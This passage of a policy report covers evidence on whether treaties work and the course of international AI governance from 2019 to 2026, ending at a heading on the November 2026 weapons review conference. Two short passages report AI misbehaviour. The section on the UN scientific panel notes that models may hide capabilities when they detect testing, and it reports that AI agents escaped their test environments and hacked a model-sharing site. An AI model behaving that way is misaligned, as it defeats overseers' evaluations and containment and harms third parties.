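| Moderate | 15 | 9 | 30 | Over 30% |
| Deep | 20 | 36 | 40 | Over 90% |
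| Very deep | 22 | 55 | 44 | Impossible |

In the last row, even perfect inspection would not deter cheating, because a cheater certain to be caught would still gain 11 overall. The partners would need a heavier penalty or a less ambitious agreement.

Lengthening the punishment for a violation helps only up to a point. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff and can punish any violation. Two periods of punishment were enough to support a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even endless punishment could support a cut of only 37.19 percent. The gain is limited because governments care less about distant losses. In the model, a loss next year counts for 95 percent of the same loss today, so losing 10 units every year for ever, starting next year, equals losing about 190 now.

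Detection can also reduce the gain from cheating, which is why Chayes and Chayes argued that likely discovery would deter a violator with or without sanctions. If the partner in the moderate agreement uncovers the violation after four months and can make it stop, the cheater gains about 3 instead of 9. But discovery deters in this way only if the partner can respond in time, so the two theories are closer than they first appear.

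### Countries that would have complied anyway

Countries choose which treaties to sign, so comparing members with non-members can be badly misleading. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) likens this to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, the drug will look harmful. Treaties tend to look more effective than they are, because the countries that sign are often those that already intended to comply.

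Von Stein tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Signatories restricted these payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for non-signatories, which makes the promise look very effective.

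Countries made much of the change before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before signing, from 70 percent to 31 percent. The IMF generally encouraged countries to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth. Beth Simmons did this in an earlier study and found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. But a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure, and may lead it both to sign and to comply. To allow for such hidden factors, von Stein estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together. If countries that were more likely to sign than expected were also less likely to have restrictions than expected, this pattern counted as evidence of a hidden cause. The estimated effect of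 signing fell to about 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract countries already willing to comply and still hold them to their promise when circumstances change. A government might also remove restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change.

They also found that most of the drop from 27 points to 13 came from other choices in the model, such as how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. Without the correction for hidden factors, von Stein's model gave an effect of 16 points, so the correction itself removed only about 3. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and got results close to Simmons's original estimate. But that method can match countries only on what researchers have measured, so it does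 not fully answer von Stein's objection.

Article VIII probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. In Simmons and Hopkins's rerun of von Stein's full model, the 95 percent range for the 13-point estimate ran from −3.5 to 28.5 points. Researchers had three decades of yearly data on a single, fairly clear rule, far more than they have for most treaties.

### The Hoffman meta-analysis

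Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led the largest attempt to combine the evidence. As he explained in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They included only treaties among more than two countries. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

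The team used a meta-analysis to statistically combine estimates from 82 higher-quality studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that these were the studies that reported enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and those 53 are not a representative sample.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues or security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for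 breaking them.

Trade treaties have some built-in advantages. A country that breaks its promise can lose access to a market, and its exporters will complain at home. Trade also produces a lot of data, so researchers are more likely to detect an effect. But the dispute over Article VIII is a reason for caution, because it concerned a finance treaty, and much of that treaty's apparent success came before countries signed.

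Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team had planned to compare fields and enforcement mechanisms before it had the results, according to its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

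Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Governments choose a treaty's enforcement mechanisms just as they choose whether to sign it, and they may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. They also left two-country treaties out of the analysis, including missile agreements with some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated, so the result for "oversight" may be little help in judging what such inspections can do.

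Pooling such different treaties also makes the results hard to interpret. To compare child labour with trade flows, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that raises trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, has a Z of 4. One that halves deaths in war, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, has a Z of 2. The second treaty matters far more, but the first scores higher because researchers can measure its effect more precisely. A low score may therefore mean that a treaty failed or that its effects were hard to measure.

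The effects of security treaties are the hardest to measure. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, it kept some countries from building nuclear weapons, but researchers cannot observe what those countries would have done without it. Almost every country has joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

The timing of the effects also has two possible explanations. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from the date of signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and entry into legal force had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may persuade governments to change. But much the same pattern would appear if governments had already begun to change before they signed, as many had with Article VIII.

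### How often treaties include monitoring and penalties

Famous treaties are a poor guide to what states usually agree to. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by Barbara Koremenos, studies a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Its chapter *Monitoring provisions* reports that 60 percent of them call for some form of monitoring, which can be as weak as each country reporting on itself.

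| Type of agreement | Monitoring | Formal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 89% | Included under security |
| All security | Not given separately | About one-sixth |
| Economics | None of the monetary agreements | Almost half |

The figure for disarmament is higher than the Uppsala database would suggest, but that database includes much older agreements. Koremenos explains the overall pattern by arguing that states pay for monitoring when they cannot otherwise see what others are doing, as with a hidden missile. Currency restrictions need less monitoring because the banks and traders they affect notice them at once.

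Security agreements seldom include punishment provisions, and economic agreements are about three times as likely to have them. In *Punishment provisions* (2016), Koremenos quotes the political scientist Charles Lipson, who wrote in 1984 that cheating in security affairs can put a rival at an "immediate and overwhelming disadvantage". The difference is odd because states facing that risk should want strong penalties.

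Some treaties may omit penalties because governments intend to punish violations but prefer not to write down how. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal penalties, while the International Coffee Agreements of 1962 to 1989 spelled theirs out in detail. Koremenos (2013), in *What's left out and why?*, built a statistical model to predict which agreements should contain punishments, then examined those that should have had them but didn't. The members of these agreements tended to have very different political systems and unequal military power. A powerful state may want to decide case by case whom to punish and how hard.

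It is therefore risky to judge enforcement from a treaty's text. A researcher who counted only written penalties would class the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unenforced, although North Korea and Iran have both faced sanctions over their nuclear programmes. A written penalty that nobody uses may also be an effective deterrent. But unwritten punishment depends on powerful states agreeing to impose it, so a state with powerful allies may reasonably expect to escape it.

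### Applying the evidence to a new technology

None of these studies included a treaty on AI, and their averages cannot predict how one would perform. The studies are more useful for deciding what to measure. Every country would comply with a compute limit set above what anyone planned to use, so researchers would need to know what companies had planned to build before they could tell whether a limit had any effect. In a mature industry, they can estimate this from past trends, but that is much less reliable for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Governments could collect declarations of existing and planned computing sites before they agree on limits, which would at least provide a baseline.

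Early signatures would probably be weak evidence too. A country with no large computing sites gives up almost nothing by promising not to train dangerous models. Changes in the plans of the countries and companies with the most chips, including changes made shortly before signing, would be much stronger evidence.

The detection formula applies to AI, but nobody knows what values to use. If a secret training run brought only a few months' commercial advantage, a moderate chance of detection and a trade penalty might be enough to deter it. If it brought a decisive military advantage, the cheater might become too strong to punish, so L would shrink as G grew. Inspectors would then have to find the violation before the training run finished, while other governments could still stop it or catch up.

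Finally, an AI treaty would require governments to control private companies, so a violation could occur because a government cheated or because it failed to supervise a company. Money and technical help might fix poor supervision, but would not stop a government from cheating.

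## AI declarations, summits and United Nations forums, 2019 to 2026

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. Between 2019 and 2026, governments instead issued declarations, collected voluntary pledges from companies, and set up two scientific panels and a United Nations forum. Awareness of AI also spread among governments. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, came to oppose governing the technology through international bodies.

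### Six declarations in seven years

| Text | Who backed it | Who did not | What later rules took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | The 36 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries | China, Russia and India, though the G20 backed similar principles a month later | The definition of an AI system |
| UNESCO recommendation, November 2021 | All 193 members of the UN's education, science and culture agency | The United States, then not a member | Assessment tools for governments |
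| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which Britain did not invite | Wider use of the term "frontier AI" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended the summit | Company safety frameworks, from a pledge made at the same summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Little so far |
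| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Little so far |

The OECD principles call for AI to be fair, transparent, secure and accountable, which hardly anyone opposes. Their definition of AI has probably mattered more. The OECD's 2023 revision defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use nearly the same words, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses very similar wording. A shared definition doesn't restrain anyone, but without one, two governments could sign the same rule and apply it to different software.

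UNESCO's recommendation goes further by rejecting the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. The EU later banned social scoring, but the ban did not originate with UNESCO, since the European Commission had proposed it seven months before UNESCO's vote. China also adopted the recommendation, but no outside body can make it comply. UNESCO followed up with an ethical impact assessment and a method for judging whether a country is ready to use AI responsibly, which *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits with helping governments find gaps in their institutions. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

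The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI summit, which Britain held a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or not. The declaration is still the best evidence that states had reached shared awareness, because the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, endorsed the same description of the danger.

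At Seoul, companies made the more specific promises. Sixteen of them, and later four more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic had already published such a framework in 2023, and the Seoul commitments turned one company's practice into something lawmakers could ask of all large developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law now call for large developers to have these frameworks.

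After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. Britain refused to sign the Paris text because it thought the text was too unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. The United States objected more broadly, with Vice President JD Vance warning in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, according to New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. A year later in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios welcomed the renaming of the meeting from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact".

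The New Delhi text had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary projects, so the United States could sign it in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

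### Did companies keep their pledges?

Critics call such texts empty. This charge is easiest to test on company pledges, because researchers can compare them with what the companies have published. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies signed later.

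*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

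A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so the low scores don't prove that they left their models unprotected. But an outsider cannot tell a company that quietly guards its weights from one that does nothing, and verification is meant to solve that problem.

The most detailed assessment of the Seoul pledge is *Evaluating AI companies' frontier safety frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit for acceptable risk or specified the model capabilities that would lead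 the company to pause development.

These criteria are stricter than the Seoul pledge, so a score of 35 percent does not mean a company broke 65 percent of its promises. The study graded companies' documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. But the missing limits are hard to excuse, because the central promise was to say when a risk becomes intolerable. Eight of the 20 signatories had no framework among the twelve.

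The pledges were weak but not quite meaningless. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing a safety report, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Neither side dismissed the pledge, and Levy and colleagues count protests that cite a rule as one sign of a working regime. But nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

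The best defence of declarations is that they give later rule-makers words to copy and reasons to meet. Bletchley led to a network of national AI safety institutes and an international scientific report, neither of which needed a treaty. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that many overlapping forums suit AI better than a single central body, because the technology changes quickly and if one forum fails another can carry on. This is a good argument for experimenting with principles and tests, but a weaker one for verification, because adding forums without inspection rights does not increase access to data centres.

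### Two scientific panels

Governments at Bletchley asked for a report on the state of the science, modelled on the work of the climate panel. The resulting International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI. Its first full edition, in January 2025, warned that "developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate" (quoted by Kerry and colleagues). According to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026), more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, and an advisory panel had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

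The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider scope and a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country, currently Bengio, from Canada, and the other from a developing country, currently the journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report every year, and it may not study military AI.

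The two panels share a leading figure, so they are less independent of each other than they look. The UN panel's advantage is that its members come from 37 countries, including Iran, Israel, Russia, China and the United States. A government that distrusts a British-backed report may find one from the UN panel harder to dismiss.

The United Nations panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. It concluded that, for now, assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. The panel found that companies largely design the tests by which others judge their models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Some models may recognise when they are being tested, and might then hide what they can do. Companies also set their own thresholds for restricting a dangerous model, without outside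 verification.

The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The ozone negotiators also had to act before the science was settled, but the damage from CFCs built up over decades. On one estimate in the United Nations report, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports.

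The panel can also issue short briefs between its annual reports. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, by September it had described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Specialists already knew most of what was in the preliminary report, since the panel summarises existing research and does not test models. The panel also has less authority than the climate panel, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. That process is slow and leads to political haggling, but governments can't easily disown a summary they have approved. The AI panel had full discretion over its text, and the report's publication does not mean that any government has accepted its findings. Unlike the ozone panels, it reports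 to a meeting that can hold discussions but not make decisions.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution created that meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Dialogue, too, must leave out military AI.

Diplomats weakened the Dialogue's mandate before adopting it. Under a July 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), governments would have negotiated a declaration on the priorities for international AI governance. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". The resolution passed by consensus, but the stronger draft might not have.

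The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers present, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A speaker in the UN transcript of the second day recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the session for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. This request was the closest the session came to the verification stage, but the Dialogue has no power to act on it.

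On September 8 the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so poorer countries need investment and help.
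- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to meet.

Few governments would publicly disagree with any of these four areas, and it would be hard to show that one had violated them. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaign groups had asked the co-chairs for red lines, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, but none of the four areas contains a ban. By the standard for policy design, the Dialogue has not started that stage.

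The Dialogue next meets in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, started in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Their common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members first decided to set up the panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether to renew both bodies' mandates. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the two bodies, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that this is the only point at which members could review them and perhaps give them "more teeth".

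Incident reporting is probably the most promising subject for New York. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Bengio asked the Security Council in September for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast and accurate reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If an agreement set a definition and a deadline, outsiders could see whether a government had kept its word. These terms would also require little of governments, so the agreement would be easier to reach but shallow in the sense that Downs and his co-authors used.

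### A second organisation in Shanghai

Nine days after the Geneva session closed, 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier at the World AI Conference, where he warned an audience largely from developing countries about an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

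Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the organization's founding members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and a group of African states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026). These seven bring the total to at least 36.

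WAICO is unusual because its members signed a treaty without first issuing a declaration. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. But a treaty can create an organisation without limiting anything. WAICO's early plans centred on training, joint research and sharing open-source models, which appeal to countries that want to use AI but can't afford to build it. The plans included no way for one member to check what another is doing with its chips.

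It is unclear whether WAICO competes with the UN or supports it. Guterres attended the signing, and China says it favours UN oversight. But China now has a forum based in Shanghai that does not include the United States among its founding members. If UN talks in New York go badly for China, it could take its proposals to WAICO instead. The Carnegie Endowment warned about this kind of forum shopping in 2024.

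### The American objection

The United States supported the OECD principles on AI under President Trump in 2019, and in 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. By September 2025 it had reversed its position. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected every attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI or govern it globally.

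In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. It lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay sided with it, while two countries abstained and 72 did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

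American officials have given several reasons for opposing the panel and the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate appealed to sovereignty in the debate on the panel, called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and urged the organisation to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The delegate also said technologies like AI would determine economic and strategic competition this century, so the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" them. In New Delhi, Kratsios added that forums such as the Dialogue sustain an atmosphere of fear.

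The panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue can't even negotiate a declaration, so the charge of regulation is literally wrong. The more serious worry is about what such bodies might lead to. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. This worry has some basis. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits either, but two years later its members adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did. The vote of 117 to 2 also shows how American interests might be outvoted if UN majorities ever gained power over AI. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject the Baruch Plan in 1946.

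The United States is still open to some cooperation on AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues and was talking to allies about certain national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The United States has also reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It objects mainly to who would make the rules, and less to the idea that AI causes problems that cross borders.

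### Everyone in the room, or the two that matter

In September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that two days earlier, twenty countries including Germany and Canada had called for a global oversight body, without American support. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). This position is easy to hold while the United States is certain to refuse such oversight, and nobody has yet tested it by asking to inspect a Chinese data centre.

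Even without the American objection, a forum that includes every country would struggle to agree on much. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pushes it towards the lowest common denominator. Some governments want slower development, while others mainly want more chips. Protecting children stood out in Geneva partly because governments disagree so little about it. Even on this issue, France, Spain and UNICEF formed their own coalition instead of waiting for everyone.

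Universal forums include countries that smaller clubs leave out. The United Nations report cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, though their people will live with the results. These countries may suspect that rules written without them protect the companies that are already ahead, and WAICO's appeal suggests that many do. Countries outside an agreement could also host computing sites that its members want to restrict, so their consent may matter more as chips spread.

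For now, AI chips are concentrated in two countries. According to the United Nations report, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 percent. An agreement between those two governments could cover 90 percent of that computing power, while one among the other 191 UN members would cover 10 percent. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's advisory group on AI, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker, saying that only a few AI companies and their home governments control the "brakes".

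## Two attempts at binding rules for AI, 2013 to 2026

Two groups of governments have tried to go beyond declarations and write binding international rules on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, finished a general treaty in 2024, but too few governments have ratified it for it to take effect. Since 2014, governments meeting in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an "instrument" over the next two years, but could not agree on whether it would be binding.

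### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though every EU country is a member. Its negotiators drafted the treaty between June 2022 and March 2024, according to the European Commission (2025), and governments began signing it in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty, a framework convention, covers AI's effects on people's rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike some proposed treaties on frontier AI, it does not limit how powerful a model may be.

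If a welfare office uses an AI system to decide whether to end a family's benefits, the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires the government to have measures in place so that the office documents the system, the family can get enough information to contest the decision, and an authority will hear the family's complaint. Other articles cover discrimination, personal data, elections and the courts. Governments must also have a way to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Each government must consider whether some uses need a ban, but the text doesn't require it to ban any.

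SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, calling the principles and duties "overbroad and fraught with caveats". This is fair criticism of the general principles, since two governments could interpret "adequate" transparency very differently. The duties on complaints are firmer, because an outsider can check whether the family in the example has anywhere to complain.

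The convention's exemptions are large. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law. *Proposed Amendments*, by the American policy group CAIDP, records that campaigners warned during drafting that a security exemption could help authoritarian governments. They wanted the text either to leave out national security or to allow only restrictions that were clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate.

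Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore spend months training a frontier model before most of the convention applied to it. Members are supposed to share information about significant risks that come up in research, but only "as appropriate".

### Each government's choice over private companies

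The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government must either apply the same principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl), reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the convention's duties to companies. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, which it had adopted three months before the convention opened for signature. The convention mostly requires what the EU had already decided to do, so for the EU it is fairly shallow in the sense that Downs and his co-authors used.

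### A binding treaty without inspectors

Each member must give one or more independent national bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. It must also write a report on its own conduct for the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

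The convention therefore requires national oversight but does not provide for verification. Policy design is also unfinished, because many of the convention's duties are vague. On Abbott and colleagues' three scales, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, much like the 1985 ozone convention.

The convention may be harder to tighten than the ozone rules were. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and every member of the convention must then accept it, whereas two thirds of the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits for everyone. But the convention's preamble allows for additional agreements on specific issues, so a smaller group of governments could write stricter rules for themselves.

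### Why the convention is not in force

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on October 28, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list shows no further ratifications up to November 9. After the fifth ratification there is a three-month wait, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month, so it cannot be in force before March 2027.

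Bosnia's ratification counts towards the three, but the EU's does not, because the EU itself is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the other two will probably come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain, which have signed but not ratified.

The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but its government now opposes governing AI through international bodies. China took no part in the drafting, so it can be invited to join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every existing member agrees. The convention is therefore unlikely to bind either country for the foreseeable future, and together they have most of the world's AI computing power.

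### Talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia and China. In 1995, members banned lasers designed to blind people, which had not yet come into wide use. This shows that the forum can act early, but its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

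In 2013 the members agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons. They held three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that any member could join, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should check whether new weapons are legal. The principles do not specify which weapons are forbidden, but they are good evidence of shared awareness, because countries that disagreed about a treaty accepted the same description of the problem.

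The group's instructions have changed gradually since then. UN (2022) gives the wording members agreed in 2021, and UN (2025) gives the wording from 2023.

| Year | What members asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
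| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

### Two tiers of rules

The group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The members accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a dispute over one paragraph can hold up all the others.

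Most of the discussion has focused on a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use within the laws of war, such as those that cannot be aimed at soldiers without also hitting civilians at random. The second would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, coverage area and operating time, and require human judgement and control suited to the situation.

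A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably be legal, because it fires at objects, close to the ship, for a few seconds at a time. A swarm of drones that searches a city for hours and attacks people who look like fighters would be much harder to justify.

Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, so the first tier adds little unless it also bans weapons that lack human control. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, one delegation asked for such a ban in early 2026. Others complained that the draft no longer included wording on predictability, traceability and reliability.

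Countries disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. Jurist reports that Russia argues it is, while the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. The case for relying on existing law is that it already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and holds commanders responsible for what they launch. A new ban could also become outdated, or prohibit a system that is more accurate than a frightened soldier.

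Most governments at the 2026 conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. A commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of an attack. If a machine finds its own target an hour after launch, the commander may never have weighed that attack, and a court may struggle to decide who is to blame. This is a good reason for the second tier's limits on time and area, which make it easier for the commander to foresee what the weapon will do.

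### The Review Conference of November 2026

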